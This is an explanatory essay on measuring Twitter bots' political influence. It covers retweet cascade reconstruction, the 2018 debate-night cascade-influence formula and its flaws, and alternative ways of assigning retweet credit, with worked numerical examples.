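# Bot scores and political influence in Twitter retweet cascades

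## Automated accounts, retweets and the question of political influence

A bot is a social media account whose posting is wholly or largely automated, with a program deciding when to post and usually what to post. Twitter, which started in 2006 and is now called X, came to have a great many bots. In *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*, Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018) attribute this to the company's open programming interface and to policies that encouraged outside developers to automate accounts. Many bots are harmless, such as those that post earthquake readings. Political researchers worry about bots that repeat partisan messages, often using the name and photograph of an invented person. Some writers use the term "social bot" only for bots that pass as people in this way, while others use it for any program that posts and interacts with people online.

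Political bots were in use before the 2016 US presidential election. Gorwa and Guilbeault mention a 2010 special election in Massachusetts in which a small network of automated accounts ran a smear campaign against one candidate. But the 2016 election made bots a public issue. Researchers reported heavy bot activity in the election conversation, and it emerged that the Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg company with links to the Russian government, had run accounts aimed at American voters. Congress summoned Facebook and Twitter to testify. By the end of January 2018, Twitter had notified about 1.4 million people that they had interacted with accounts potentially connected to the agency (Twitter, 2018).

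Strong claims about bots' political influence have persisted. Rodič (2025), in *Social Media Bot Detection Research*, concludes that bots are "likely the most powerful technological tool" for people who want to manipulate public opinion for political gain. Twitter, however, counted only 50,258 automated accounts with Russian links that tweeted about the election, roughly 0.016% of all accounts on the service at the time. That share is small, but it doesn't measure influence, since a few accounts with the right followers can spread a message widely.

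In *#DEBATENIGHT*, Rizoiu, Graham and colleagues (2018) estimated each account's influence from the timing of retweets during the first presidential debate of 2016. They found that the average account with a high bot rating was 2.5 times as influential as the average account with a low one. They did not estimate the influence of bots as a group.

### What Twitter records when people retweet

Retweeting means sharing someone else's tweet with one's own followers. Users invented the practice by copying a tweet and typing "RT" and the author's name in front of it, and Twitter added a button for it in 2009. According to Twitter's help pages, a tweet shared with the button appears under the original author's name, with a small line naming the retweeter. A retweet cascade is an original tweet and all its retweets, in chronological order.

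Suppose Ana posts a tweet about a debate, and Ben, who follows her, retweets it. Cara follows Ben but not Ana, and she retweets it after seeing Ben's retweet. Dan, who follows only Cara, then retweets it too. The tweet has travelled in a chain from Ana to Ben to Cara to Dan, but the data Twitter supplies to researchers link all three retweets directly to Ana. A cascade drawn from those data is a star, with Ana in the middle and the other three each connected only to her.

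The star shape follows from how the retweet button works. *Building the Retweet Button* (King, 2023), an engineer's recollection of the project, describes a new field in Twitter's storage that held a reference to the original tweet. Twitter's developer reference page *Tweet object* confirms that a retweet of a retweet includes a copy of the original but no record of the retweet in between. There were decent reasons for this design. Hand-copied retweets had left readers unsure who wrote what, and a link to the original let Twitter show a reader one copy of a tweet that five friends had passed on, instead of five.

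This design makes influence harder to study. The star attributes three retweets to Ana and none to Ben or Cara, although Dan would never have seen the tweet without them. If Ben is a bot, the raw data don't show that his retweet reached anyone. This matters because retweeting other people's posts is much of what political bots are supposed to do.

Researchers therefore have to infer the path. A diffusion tree is one possible account of who retweeted from whom within a cascade. Ana's cascade allows six trees, because Ben can only have retweeted from Ana, Cara from Ana or Ben, and Dan from any of the three. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) describes a common rule, which is to credit whichever of the retweeter's friends posted or retweeted the tweet most recently. Other methods spread the credit over several candidates.

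Rankings of influential accounts change substantially when retweet cascades are reconstructed. In *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion*, DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024) ranked Twitter accounts by the number of retweets they drew, first using the raw star-shaped records, which link every retweet to the original poster, and then using cascades reconstructed by guessing each retweeter's likely source. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.19 to 0.33, depending on the settings, where 1 would mean the same order. Accounts with many retweets in the raw data mostly lost influence in the reconstruction, while 91% of accounts gained a little. Nobody has a true record to check the reconstructed cascades against, so the result is good evidence that the star-shaped records are a risky basis for naming influential accounts, but much weaker evidence for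 any particular replacement.

The debate-night researchers wanted to estimate cascade influence, the average number of later retweets that descend, directly or indirectly, from one of an account's tweets or retweets. In the true chain above, Ana's tweet has three descendants, Ben's retweet has two, Cara's has one and Dan's has none.

### Bots, bot scores, fake people and coordinated accounts

The word "bot" has caused confusion for decades. Gorwa and Guilbeault point out that people writing about social media sometimes cite estimates that bots produce more than half of all web traffic, but those bots are mostly crawlers that index pages for search engines and never post anything. In Twitter research, the more serious confusion is between automated accounts and three other groups that overlap with them.

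Outsiders usually can't see whether a program runs an account, so researchers use a classifier to rate how much the account resembles known bots. This rating, usually from 0 to 1, is called the bot score (or "botness" in some papers). A study then picks a threshold and counts accounts that score above it as bots. Here, a "likely bot" is an account that a study puts in its bot group based on its score, and a "likely human" is one it puts in the human group, whatever the accounts really are.

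Bot classifiers can label many human-run accounts as bots, an error called a false positive. According to *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022), the most widely known classifier, Botometer, wrongly rated the accounts of Reuters and the US president as bots, along with those of 35.9% of the staff of the German news agency dpa. Rizoiu and colleagues, who used the same tool under its earlier name, BotOrNot, warn that accounts run by teams of people, such as those of organisations, often get high bot scores.

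Detectors also miss some bots. Older bots were often recognizable by their repetitive wording and heavy use of hashtags, but *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026) reports that generative AI now lets bots write human-like text, which defeats detectors that rely on content. This is a bigger problem for studies of recent elections than for studies of 2016.

Some fake accounts are run by people rather than software. The Internet Research Agency used both kinds on Twitter. According to the *Mueller Report*, the US special counsel's 2019 report on Russian interference, its employees operated accounts posing as individual Americans, while a separate network of automated accounts repeated existing content. Two of the most successful personas were @Jenn_Abrams, a supposed conservative commentator with 70,000 followers, and @TEN_GOP, which posed as the Tennessee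 Republican Party and had 136,000. Rizoiu and colleagues call both of them "Russian-controlled bots" in the introduction to their paper, although the agency's employees ran them by hand.

Such accounts are usually called "trolls", but sources define the term differently. *The Art of Social Bots* (2019) treats trolls as real users and excludes them from social bots even when they are malicious. Salamanos and Iordanou (2020), in *Did State-sponsored Trolls Shape the 2016 US Presidential Election Discourse?*, define a troll as an account that deliberately spreads disinformation or stirs up conflict, and allow that a program may be running it. Twitter listed 3,841 accounts linked to the Internet Research Agency separately from the 50,258 automated accounts. Even with its internal records, the company made mistakes, and it later attributed to Venezuela 228 of the accounts it had tied to Russia.

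Coordinated accounts are accounts that act together unusually closely, whether programs or people run them. Fifty volunteers who agree in a group chat to retweet a candidate within the same minute are coordinated without any automation. A bot that reposts headlines on its own is not coordinated. Edgett (2018), in *Sean Edgett's Answers to Questions for the Record*, written for the Senate Judiciary Committee on Twitter's behalf, made this distinction when he described a search for election content from automated accounts or from "human-coordinated activity".

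An account can belong to several of these groups at once. The agency's automated network was presumably also coordinated, its personas were fake and coordinated, and some accounts of either kind may have had low bot scores. A finding about likely bots is strictly a finding about accounts with high scores, and busy newsrooms may account for part of it. It also provides little information about the hand-run personas, which a ban on automation would not remove.

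### Activity, average influence and total effect

People who ask whether bots mattered in an election may be asking how active bots were, how influential the average bot was, or how much bots as a group changed what people saw. Activity is the easiest to measure because it requires only a reliable way to identify bots and a count of their tweets and retweets. Measuring average influence requires some guess about the hidden paths of retweets. The effect of bots as a group is the hardest to measure because it requires a comparison with what people would have seen without them.

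Amplification here means an increase in how many people see or share a post, compared with what would have happened without the accounts in question. The word is often used more loosely. Twitter's page for developers, for instance, describes any retweet as a way to amplify a tweet. In the stricter sense, a retweet by a bot that nobody follows amplifies a tweet only if it changes what the platform shows to other people.

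An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. During an evening of tweets about a town election, 990 people post twice each and 10 bots post 20 times each. The average bot is therefore ten times as active as the average person, though bots supply only 200 of the 2,180 posts. For simplicity, nobody retweets a retweet. People's posts get 0.2 retweets each on average. Nine of the bots get none, and the tenth gets five per post, so the ten bots average 0.5 per post. This makes the average bot 2.5 times as influential as the average person, even though only one bot has any influence.

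The tenth bot drew 100 retweets in total, and the people drew 396. Suppose that 90 of the bot's 100 retweets came from the other nine bots, which have no followers, and that the remaining ten came from people who had already seen the same message from the local newspaper and would have shared it anyway. Without the bots, the same people would still see and share the message. Amplification would therefore be zero or close to it, even though the ratio would still be 2.5.

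Bots can also add many people to a post's audience even when their average cascade influence is low. For example, suppose 5,000 bots each retweet one candidate's post to 20 real followers who would not otherwise have seen it, and hardly anyone retweets it further. The average bot then scores below the average person on cascade influence, but as many as 100,000 extra people have seen the post.

Something like the first pattern appears in real data. Salamanos and Iordanou collected 152.5 million tweets from the seven weeks before the 2016 election, including tweets from 822 accounts that Twitter had identified as state-sponsored trolls. The study is about trolls, so it can't substitute for a study of bots. Based on the paper's totals, the trolls averaged about 43 tweets each, against 15 for everyone else. The difference in influence was far larger. In the inferred trees for cascades with at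 least 100 retweeters, the average troll directly influenced 383 users and the average regular user about five.

But only 233 trolls took part in those cascades, alongside 3.6 million regular users. Multiplying the averages by the numbers of accounts gives the trolls about 89,000 of some 19.5 million instances of direct influence, a little under half of one percent. One troll made the top 100 accounts by influence, and four made the top 1,000. Salamanos and Iordanou conclude that regular users drove the spread of viral posts. That seems right as far as retweets go, but "regular" only means that Twitter had not listed the account as a troll, and Twitter had since suspended 23% of the regular accounts in the top 100. The troll percentage also leaves out people who read a troll's tweet without retweeting it and includes people who would have shared the same link from somebody else, so it doesn't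 measure how much trolls amplified content.

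## Estimating influence when the path of a retweet is hidden

Twitter's data show when each tweet in a cascade appeared, which account posted it and how many followers that account had. Rizoiu and colleagues estimated influence from those facts alone, without any record of who follows whom. Methods for inferring the network through which posts travel existed in 2018, but they relied on a fairly small group of accounts taking part in many cascades. The debate data instead contained 1.5 million accounts and only two hours of tweets.

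The common rule for inferring paths picks one source for every retweet, which produces one diffusion tree per cascade. Rizoiu and colleagues instead kept every possible tree, gave each one a probability, and set out to find a tweet's average number of descendants across all of them.

Ana's cascade of four tweets allowed 1 × 2 × 3, or six, trees, and a cascade of n tweets allows 1 × 2 × … × (n − 1), written (n − 1)!. A cascade of five allows 24, and one of 100 allows about $10^{156}$, far more than any computer could list. The method is practical only because a program can work out the average without listing every tree.

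### Who retweeted whom

The calculation starts from the probability that a given retweet came from a given earlier tweet. Rizoiu and colleagues assumed that people prefer fresh tweets and that they prefer to retweet accounts with many followers. Each earlier tweet therefore has a weight, which starts at the poster's follower count and decays exponentially as the tweet ages. The probability that tweet j came from tweet i is tweet i's share of all the weight in the cascade at the moment j appears:

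$$p_{ij} = \frac{f_i\,e^{-r(t_j-t_i)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{j-1} f_k\,e^{-r(t_j-t_k)}}$$

In this formula, $f_i$ is the follower count of the account that posted tweet i, $t_i$ is the time of the tweet in seconds, and r sets the speed of the decay. The paper's main text gives r as 0.00068 per second, so a tweet loses half its weight about every 17 minutes.

Suppose an account with 1,000 followers posts a tweet, v1. An account with 9,000 followers retweets it 100 seconds later (v2), and a third account retweets it 600 seconds after the original (v3). When v3 appears, v1 is 600 seconds old and its weight is 1,000 × $e^{-0.408}$, or about 665. v2 is 500 seconds old and its weight is 9,000 × $e^{-0.34}$, or about 6,406. The weights add up to 7,071, so $p_{13}$ ≈ 0.094 and $p_{23}$ ≈ 0.906.

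If the second account had 10 followers instead of 9,000, its weight would fall to about 7, and $p_{23}$, the probability that the third account copied it, would fall from 0.91 to 0.011. The follower count alone causes this drop, since the order and timing of the tweets stay the same. In both cases, nobody knows whom the third account really copied.

Timing usually affects a tweet's weight much less than follower count does. Posting 100 seconds later raises v2's weight by 7% relative to v1's, while having more followers raises it ninefold. In general, posting 17 minutes later than another account has the same effect as having twice as many followers. Over the two hours of the debate data, posting later can raise the weight by a factor of at most about 134, whereas follower counts ranged from zero to more than ten million.

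The time of v3 does not affect the probabilities. If the third account had waited two hours, both weights would have shrunk by the same factor, and the probabilities would still be 0.094 and 0.906. This is a peculiarity of exponential decay, and it has a large effect on the final scores.

Rizoiu and colleagues chose r using 20 real cascades. The true paths in these were also unknown, so the researchers collected the list of accounts that each participant followed. They then looked for the value of r whose probabilities best predicted which of the earlier accounts in a cascade a retweeter followed. This test is indirect, because a retweeter who follows five of the earlier accounts retweeted from only one of them. People are also, by definition, more likely to follow accounts with many followers, so a formula built on follower counts could do fairly well on this test while being poor at finding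 the true source. The appendix gives the best value of r as 0.00062 rather than 0.00068, but the difference is slight (a half-life of 18.6 minutes instead of 17).

The more serious limitation is that the formula does not account for who could have seen what. In the earlier example, Dan follows only Cara, so he can only have found the tweet through her. The formula would still give most of the credit for his retweet to whichever of Ana, Ben and Cara had the most followers, unless they had posted a long time apart. Ram and Rizoiu (2021) later tried to fix this in *Conductance and Influence-Capital* by multiplying each weight by another term. In one version of their model, this term is larger when the retweeter follows the account being credited. In another, it is larger when the two accounts write in similar language.

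The 2018 formula also doesn't distinguish human followers from bots, which is a drawback in a study of bots. If v2 belongs to a bot whose 9,000 followers are other bots that nobody reads, the formula still makes v2 the likely source of v3.

### Adding up the credit

Knowing the likely source of each retweet isn't enough, because influence can pass through several accounts. Rizoiu and colleagues therefore defined a pairwise influence, $m_{ij}$, for every pair of tweets in a cascade. In its plainest form, this is the probability that tweet j descends from tweet i, whether directly or through other retweets:

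$$m_{ij} = \sum_{k=i}^{j-1} m_{ik}\,p_{kj} \quad (i<j), \qquad m_{ii}=1$$

Tweet j must have come from some earlier tweet k, and j descends from i if k does. So the formula multiplies the probability that k descends from i by the probability that j came from k, and adds up the results for every possible k. (Setting $m_{ii}$ to 1 covers the case in which j came straight from i.) A program can compute these values from the start of the cascade to the end, using the ones it already has, without drawing a tree. The formula printed in the paper squares $p_{kj}$, but the program the researchers released does not. The version without the square makes the printed one easier to understand.

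In the three-tweet example, v2 can only have come from v1, so $m_{12}$ = 1. For v3 there are two routes back to v1, one direct and one through v2:

$$m_{13} = p_{13} + m_{12}\,p_{23} = 0.094 + 0.906 = 1$$

The only route from v3 back to v2 is the direct one, so $m_{23}$ = 0.906.

Multiplying the probabilities requires assuming that each account chooses whom to copy independently of how the earlier tweets in the cascade were connected. Rizoiu and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that people decide for themselves whom to retweet and can see the tweet's history when they do. In their appendix, they concede that it is a "strong assumption" and contrast it with leading cascade models, in which each retweet makes further retweets more likely.

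*Birdspotter* (Ram, Kong and Rizoiu, 2021), a later paper by some of the same researchers, says that the 2018 method assumes retweets follow a Hawkes process, in which every event temporarily raises the rate of new events. If each tweet generates retweets at a rate proportional to its weight, then $p_{ij}$ is tweet i's share of the total rate at the moment j appears. The independence assumption also follows, because the sources of different events in a Hawkes process are independent once the event times are known. This is a better justification for the formula than two loose claims about what people like to retweet, but it doesn't make the estimates more accurate, because the follower counts and the decay rate enter the formula in the same way.

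A tweet's score is the sum of its pairwise influence over all later tweets in the cascade. An account's score, its cascade influence, is the mean over all the tweets and retweets that it posted, written here as the set T(u):

$$\varphi(v_i)=\sum_{j=i+1}^{n} m_{ij}, \qquad \varphi(u)=\frac{1}{|T(u)|}\sum_{v\in T(u)}\varphi(v)$$

In the example, v1 scores 2, v2 scores 0.906 and v3 scores 0. The last retweet in a cascade always scores 0 because nothing comes after it.

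One sentence in the paper's appendix describes an account's influence as the sum of its tweets' scores rather than the mean. This is probably a mistake, since the main text and the tutorial for the released program both use the mean. The difference matters in a study of bots because an account could raise a summed score just by posting more, which would mix activity with influence. The mean drops with every retweet that draws no further retweets.

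According to the paper, the calculation takes O($n^3$) time, which means it grows with the cube of the cascade's length. It has $n$ steps, each with up to about $n^2$ multiplications. A cascade of 1,000 tweets took 34 seconds on an ordinary computer. At that rate of growth, a cascade of 10,000 would take more than nine hours.

### What the score responds to

Every retweet in a cascade descends from the original tweet, whichever tree is the true one. $m_{1j}$ is therefore 1 for every retweet $j$, and the original tweet's score is its number of retweets, which Twitter already records. Modelling the hidden paths provides new information only about the people who retweet, not about those who start cascades.

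Retweeters' scores are almost as simple. When v2 appears, v1 is 100 seconds old and has a weight of 934, while v2 has its full 9,000. v2 therefore holds 90.6% of the weight in the cascade so far, and v3 has a 90.6% chance of descending from it, as before. Suppose a fourth account joins. If it copies v1 or v2, it chooses between them in the same proportions as v3 did, because both weights have shrunk by the same factor. If it copies v3, it descends from v2 if v3 does, which also has a probability of 90.6%. Either way, the fourth tweet has a 90.6% chance of descending from v2, and so does every later tweet, whoever posts it.

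So a retweet's share of the credit is fixed as soon as it appears, and its score is that share times the number of retweets that come later:

$$\varphi(v_i) = (n-i)\,\frac{f_i}{\sum_{k=1}^{i} f_k\,e^{-r(t_i-t_k)}}$$

Output from *Cascade Influence*, the program that Rizoiu and colleagues released, supports this. The program comes with 20 test cascades about the *Sydney Morning Herald*, an Australian newspaper, and a tutorial that prints some of the scores. In the first cascade, an account with 991 followers posted the original tweet, and one with 1,352 followers retweeted it 127 seconds later. Under the default settings, the retweeter's share of the weight at that point was 0.579. Multiplying this by the 58 later retweets gives 33.59. The program also counts each tweet as its own descendant, which raises the total to 34.59, the score printed in the tutorial.

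The timing of later retweets therefore has no effect on an account's score. If an account retweets after hours of silence and a hundred people follow, its score is the same whether they retweet within a minute or the next day, even though the quick response looks like evidence of influence. The method uses retweet times only to determine how old the earlier tweets were when an account joined in, not to detect bursts.

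Another of the test cascades shows the effect. About a day after the original tweet, an account with 516,718 followers retweeted it. Five more retweets followed in a little over four minutes, and the big account plausibly caused them. Others came over the next day, and the last four came more than five days later. With the default settings, the formula gives the big account 97% of the credit for each of the 32 later retweets, including the last four.

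A bot could benefit from this in the same way, because an account that is quick to retweet things that are about to become popular will score well whether or not it helps to make them popular. Suppose that v1, the tweet from the account with 1,000 followers, gets 10,000 retweets because a television presenter reads it out. The account behind v2 was the first to retweet it and has 9,000 followers, so it gets credit for about 9,060 of the 9,999 later retweets, even if none of its followers saw the tweet.

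Different accounts' scores also overlap. In the three-tweet example, the cascade has two retweets but the scores add up to 2.906, because v3 counts fully towards v1 and again, at 0.906, towards v2. In long cascades, the same retweet can count towards dozens of accounts. So even if every probability were correct, multiplying the average score of likely bots by the number of likely bots would not give the number of retweets that bots were responsible for.

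### The squared probability in the published formula

The recursion printed in the paper is

$$m_{ij} = \sum_{k=i}^{j-1} m_{ik}\,p_{kj}^{\,2}$$

The square appears in the main formula, in the steps of the algorithm, in a three-tweet illustration and throughout the derivation in the appendix, so it is not a typing error.

Rizoiu and colleagues count the same uncertainty twice. They first give each tree a probability by multiplying the probabilities of all its links. Then, when they estimate how many tweets a given tweet reached within each tree, they multiply the probabilities of the links along the path again. But a tree fully specifies who retweeted whom, so a path from one tweet to another either exists in it or doesn't, and should count as 1 or 0. The tree's probability already accounts for the uncertainty about whether the tree is right.

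The three-tweet example shows the double counting with only two trees. v3 came from v1 in the first tree and from v2 in the second. v1 has two descendants in both trees, so its average must be 2. The appendix's method instead counts 1.094 descendants for v1 in the first tree (1 for v2 and 0.094 for v3) and 1.906 in the second. Weighting these by the trees' probabilities gives 0.094 × 1.094 + 0.906 × 1.906, or 1.83. This also conflicts with the same appendix's definition of a tweet's influence as the expected number of times that people retweet it, directly or through its descendants.

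| Followers of v2 | $p_{23}$ | v1, plain | v1, squared | v2, plain | v2, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 0.906 | 2 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.011 | 2 | 1.98 | 0.011 | 0.0001 |

Squaring makes retweeters' scores even more sensitive to follower counts. Going from 10 followers to 9,000 multiplies v2's score by about 86 in the plain version and by more than 7,000 in the squared version.

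With only three tweets, the two versions give v1 fairly similar scores, but in longer cascades they can differ greatly. Suppose an original tweet gets 100 retweets within a few seconds, and every account involved has the same number of followers. The original's plain score is 100. Its squared score is about 2.6 and would stay below 2.7 however many more such retweets the tweet received. Squaring lowers the score when the source of a retweet is uncertain. If a hundred accounts are equally likely to be the source, each has a probability of 0.01, and the squares of those probabilities add up to 0.01, while the probabilities themselves add up to 1.

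Now suppose that the original poster has ten million followers and the 100 retweeters have 300 each. The source of each retweet is almost certain, and the squared score is 99.7, almost 40 times higher than for the other tweet, which also had 100 retweets. One could defend the square as a deliberate discount for uncertain links, though Rizoiu and colleagues don't offer that defence, and a squared score still doesn't estimate the number of descendants. A comparison of two groups of accounts could give quite different results with and without the square, particularly if one group contained a few accounts with very large followings.

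Ram and Rizoiu derive the recursion again for their later model and count each link only once. They present the 2018 measure as a special case of that model, but they write its formula without the square and don't mention that the earlier paper included it.

### The released program and birdspotter

*Cascade Influence* uses the plain recursion and departs from the paper's main text in several other ways. For example, it counts a tweet's influence on itself, which adds exactly 1 to every score. The paper is inconsistent about this, because the sum in the main text starts with the next tweet while the last formula in the appendix includes the tweet itself.

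Including self-influence adds 1 to every score, which changes the ratios between scores but not the ranking of accounts. In a hypothetical example where likely bots average 5 and likely humans 2 with self-influence included, the average likely bot is 2.5 times as influential as the average likely human. Without self-influence, the averages are 4 and 1, and the ratio is 4. The best-known result of the debate study is a ratio of this kind, so it would be useful to know whether the researchers included self-influence.

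The program's default decay rate is 0.000068 per second, a tenth of the value in the paper. The instructions describe this number as the paper's r, so one of the two values is probably a typo. At the slower rate, a tweet takes about 2.8 hours to lose half its weight. This makes little difference in the three-tweet example, where $p_{23}$ only falls from 0.906 to 0.901, because the tweets are so close together. It would matter more over the two hours of the debate data, where the largest possible advantage from freshness would drop from about 134-fold to 1.6-fold, and follower counts would almost entirely determine the probabilities.

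The program also treats accounts with no followers as if they had one follower. Some fix like this is necessary because, if the original poster has no followers, the formula for the source of the first retweet becomes zero divided by zero, even though there is only one possible source.

Birdspotter, the tool that Ram and colleagues describe in their 2021 paper, lets researchers use the method without writing their own programs. It takes a file of tweets and returns an influence score for each account, along with a bot score from its own classifier. It uses the plain influence formula, including self-influence, which the paper attributes to the 2018 study. The follower count in the formula has an adjustable exponent, which is 1 by default, so the default weights are the same as in 2018.

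The birdspotter paper gives a default decay rate of 0.00068, tuned on what it describes as a large collection of cascades, though the 2018 appendix mentions only 20. The tool's documentation gives the default as 0.000068, so anyone who kept the default may have used a decay rate one tenth of the one in the paper they cite.

For each retweet, birdspotter reports the single most likely source. Because all weights shrink at the same rate, the most likely source stays the same until an account joins with a weight greater than that source's remaining weight. In one of the *Sydney Morning Herald* cascades, the original poster had 120,735 followers, and at the slower decay rate the original tweet is the most likely source of 132 of the 137 retweets. The result is almost the same star as in Twitter's raw data. That may be correct, but the method would give the same result if most of those people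 had seen the tweet through someone else.

Rizoiu and colleagues don't say which version of the recursion produced their debate results. The plain one seems more likely, because it's in the program they released and both later papers treat it as the 2018 method. The debate paper reports that an account with no followers that started a cascade of 58 tweets was among the most influential 1%. The printed formula can't give that account a score, so the program they ran must have differed from it in at least that respect. This evidence about the square is only circumstantial, and it doesn't settle which decay rate they used or whether they counted self-influence. Running the different versions on the debate tweets would show how much the 2.5 ratio depends on those choices.

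## Checks on the influence estimate and other ways to measure influence

No record shows who really retweeted from whom during the 2016 debate, so nobody can check the influence scores against the true paths. Rizoiu and colleagues tested their method on artificial cascades whose paths they knew, and compared its scores for the debate accounts with two simpler measures. Later researchers compared the scores with human judgements and showed how much the results of such methods depend on their assumptions.

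### The test on simulated cascades

The test used an artificial network of 1,000 users. A program chose a random number of follow links, between 500 and a million, and placed each link between two randomly chosen users. A message then spread from one user. Every link had a random delay, and each user received the message by the quickest route. The program simulated 1,000 cascades from the same starting user. It recorded the routes, so the researchers could count how many users the message reached through each user and average that count over the cascades.

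They then ran their method without the routes and compared its scores with the true averages. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when the order is identical, was 0.88. Agreement was closest for the most and least influential users.

This shows that the calculation can recover a reasonable ranking without any information about paths. But the simulated cascades were easier than real ones. On Twitter, the formula's scores depend mostly on follower counts, and the test hardly checked that part of the formula. When a program places links at random, no user ends up with thousands of times as many followers as another, and the appendix doesn't mention follower counts when it describes the test. If everyone has about the same weight and the decay is slight, the formula gives the i-th account in a cascade of n a score of about (n − i)/i. In a cascade of 1,000, the second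 account would score 499, the tenth 99 and the 500th 1, whoever they were. Users who get a message early tend to pass it on to more people, so simply ranking users by how early they usually arrive might have done nearly as well. Rizoiu and colleagues don't report that comparison.

The simulated network also had no search page, no television and no bots, and every user the message could reach received it and passed it on. The network was probably very dense. If the program drew the number of links evenly from its range, the average user followed about half of the others.

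A rank correlation also ignores the size of the scores. For example, squaring two accounts' scores keeps their order but turns a ratio of 2.5 into 6.25. A method could therefore have a Spearman correlation of 0.88 with the truth and still get the ratio between two groups badly wrong, and the simulation doesn't test for that.

### Comparison with follower counts and cascade sizes

The first of the two simpler measures was follower count. Its Pearson correlation with estimated influence, which measures how closely the two fit a straight line, was only 0.42. Follower count misses accounts with small followings whose tweets spread anyway. For example, one pro-Trump account with two followers posted a single tweet during the debate. The tweet got 18 retweets, which put the account in the top 1% by influence.

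The second measure was mean cascade size, the average number of people who retweeted an account's own tweets. About 55% of the accounts never started a cascade, and 72.3% of those that did got no retweets, so only about one account in eight had a value above zero. This measure misses people who spread other people's tweets. The actor Seth MacFarlane, with 10.8 million followers, and the comedian Michael Ian Black, with 2.1 million, started no cascades but were in the top 0.01% by estimated influence.

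Rizoiu and colleagues present these cases as an advantage of their method. The celebrities are weak evidence for it, though, because the formula usually gives an account with millions of followers most of the credit for any retweets that come after its own. It's plausible that MacFarlane was influential, but the method assumes that accounts with that many followers are.

Crediting the small pro-Trump account with all 18 retweets doesn't require a model either, because Twitter's records link them to its tweet. The estimate adds a single scale for measuring the influence of both people who start cascades and people who pass them on. On that scale, the influence of a celebrity's retweet relative to an unknown user's original tweet depends on the assumptions about follower counts and decay.

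Among the accounts in both the bottom 1% by followers and the top 1% by influence, half had very high bot scores or had since been suspended by Twitter. A tweet from an account that nobody follows can spread because people find it through a hashtag or because the account's operator also runs the accounts that retweet it, and the influence score is the same in both cases.

### Other ways to assign the credit

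Counting the retweets an account receives requires only the records Twitter supplies. This measure credits only the account that wrote the tweet, so an account that never writes its own tweets scores zero, no matter how many people it reaches.

Network centrality measures rate an account by its position among other accounts. The best known is PageRank, which Google's founders devised for web pages. An account's PageRank is roughly the share of time that someone moving at random along the network's links would spend at that account, so it is high for accounts that other high-ranking accounts link to. If the links are follows, a researcher needs the follow lists of everyone involved, and an account can rank high without posting anything about the debate. Rizoiu and colleagues object to centrality for the second reason, saying that it measures only the potential to be influential.

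Using retweets as the links deals with that objection, but a retweet network built from Twitter's raw records still doesn't credit people for passing tweets on. It also joins retweets of different tweets into a single path. If Ben retweets Cara on schools and Ana retweets Ben on taxes, the network contains a path from Cara to Ana that no tweet took. Maggioni, Manfredi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Direct Retweets*, followed paths of several steps through about three million Italian retweets from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. As the paths got longer, some political communities became more prominent and others less so, and neither their size nor the direct retweets between them fully explained the shifts. Maggioni and colleagues say that these paths aren't the routes of real tweets.

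A third approach is to rebuild each cascade from follower lists, linking each retweeter to the account they follow that posted the tweet most recently before them. This assigns more influence to accounts that retweet shortly before their followers do. *Interaction strength analysis to model retweet cascade graphs* (Zola, Cola and colleagues, 2020) reports that Twitter's download limits made fetching lists of friends and followers take six times as long as fetching people's recent tweets. The lists also show whom people follow on the day of the download, which may be months after the retweet. Some retweeters follow nobody who posted the tweet before them. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* assumes that they found the tweet through Twitter's trends or search, and leaves them detached from the tree.

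The latest poster may not deserve the credit for a retweet. *A Data-driven Study of Influences in Twitter Communities* (2013) credits the first followed account that posted the message, and reports that a model built on this rule predicted the spread of messages better than a standard alternative. The two rules can credit different accounts when the retweeting user follows several that posted the message.

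Zola and colleagues instead rebuilt cascades from past interactions. For each retweeter, they counted how often that person had quoted, replied to or retweeted each earlier account in the cascade during the previous two years. In their preferred version, a quote counts 1, a reply 0.7 and a retweet 0.35. Retweets count least because Twitter's records of them point to the original author, which is the problem the method is meant to solve. They then linked each retweeter to the account with the highest total, using follower lists for people with no past interactions. This method favors accounts that people already engage with, so people with other contacts in the cascade would rarely be linked to a bot that nobody interacts with.

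Zola and colleagues tested this method on 16,304 Italian political tweets from early 2020. It left an average of 2.3% of the accounts in a cascade without a link, compared with 6.7% when they used follower lists alone. The method therefore finds a source more often, but this doesn't show that the source is correct. In one cascade of 106 retweets, the follower-list tree contained two prominent retweeters with no connection to the tweet's author, while the interaction tree gave the author a much larger role. Zola and colleagues then tried a variant that first links all the author's followers directly to the author. In a cascade of 1,180 retweets, the basic version gave central roles to several retweeters, while the variant left the author dominant.

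The method that takes the least computation uses only the order in which accounts join a cascade. *A Novel Approach to Participant-Level Influence Calculation in Viral Cascades* (Hagar, Wahedi and Dunford, 2023) describes a score that gives an account points for each cascade it joins, with more points for joining early and for having many people join later. They designed it for datasets too large for more detailed models. The score is the sum of these points, not their average, so an account gains by joining more cascades. A bot that instantly retweeted everything from a popular politician could score very well. The formula has an optional term that removes posts nobody viewed, but it requires data on views.

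### One small cascade, several rankings

An invented cascade shows how these choices change a ranking. Iris posts a tweet, and Jon, Kate, Leo, Mia and Noah retweet it in that order, at five-minute intervals. Jon, Kate and Leo follow only Iris and have replied only to her. Mia follows Jon and Leo, and Noah follows Jon, Kate and Leo. Mia and Noah often reply to Jon and have never replied to anyone else in the cascade.

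The table gives each account's number of descendants under three methods, along with the retweets Twitter would credit to it. The column for the 2018 method uses the plain recursion and the decay rate in the paper's main text.

| Account | Followers | Retweets received | 2018 method | Latest followed account | Past interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 1,000 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Jon | 200 | 0 | 0.79 | 0 | 2 |
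| Kate | 20,000 | 0 | 2.88 | 0 | 0 |
| Leo | 300 | 0 | 0.03 | 2 | 0 |
| Mia | 100 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Noah | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three reconstructions agree about Iris, but each ranks a different person as the most influential retweeter. The 2018 method ranks Kate highest because she has the most followers. The follower-list rule ranks Leo highest because, of the accounts that Mia and Noah follow, his was the last to retweet before they did. Using past interactions puts Jon highest, as would the rule that credits the first followed account. PageRank on the raw retweet records would put Iris first and leave the other five tied.

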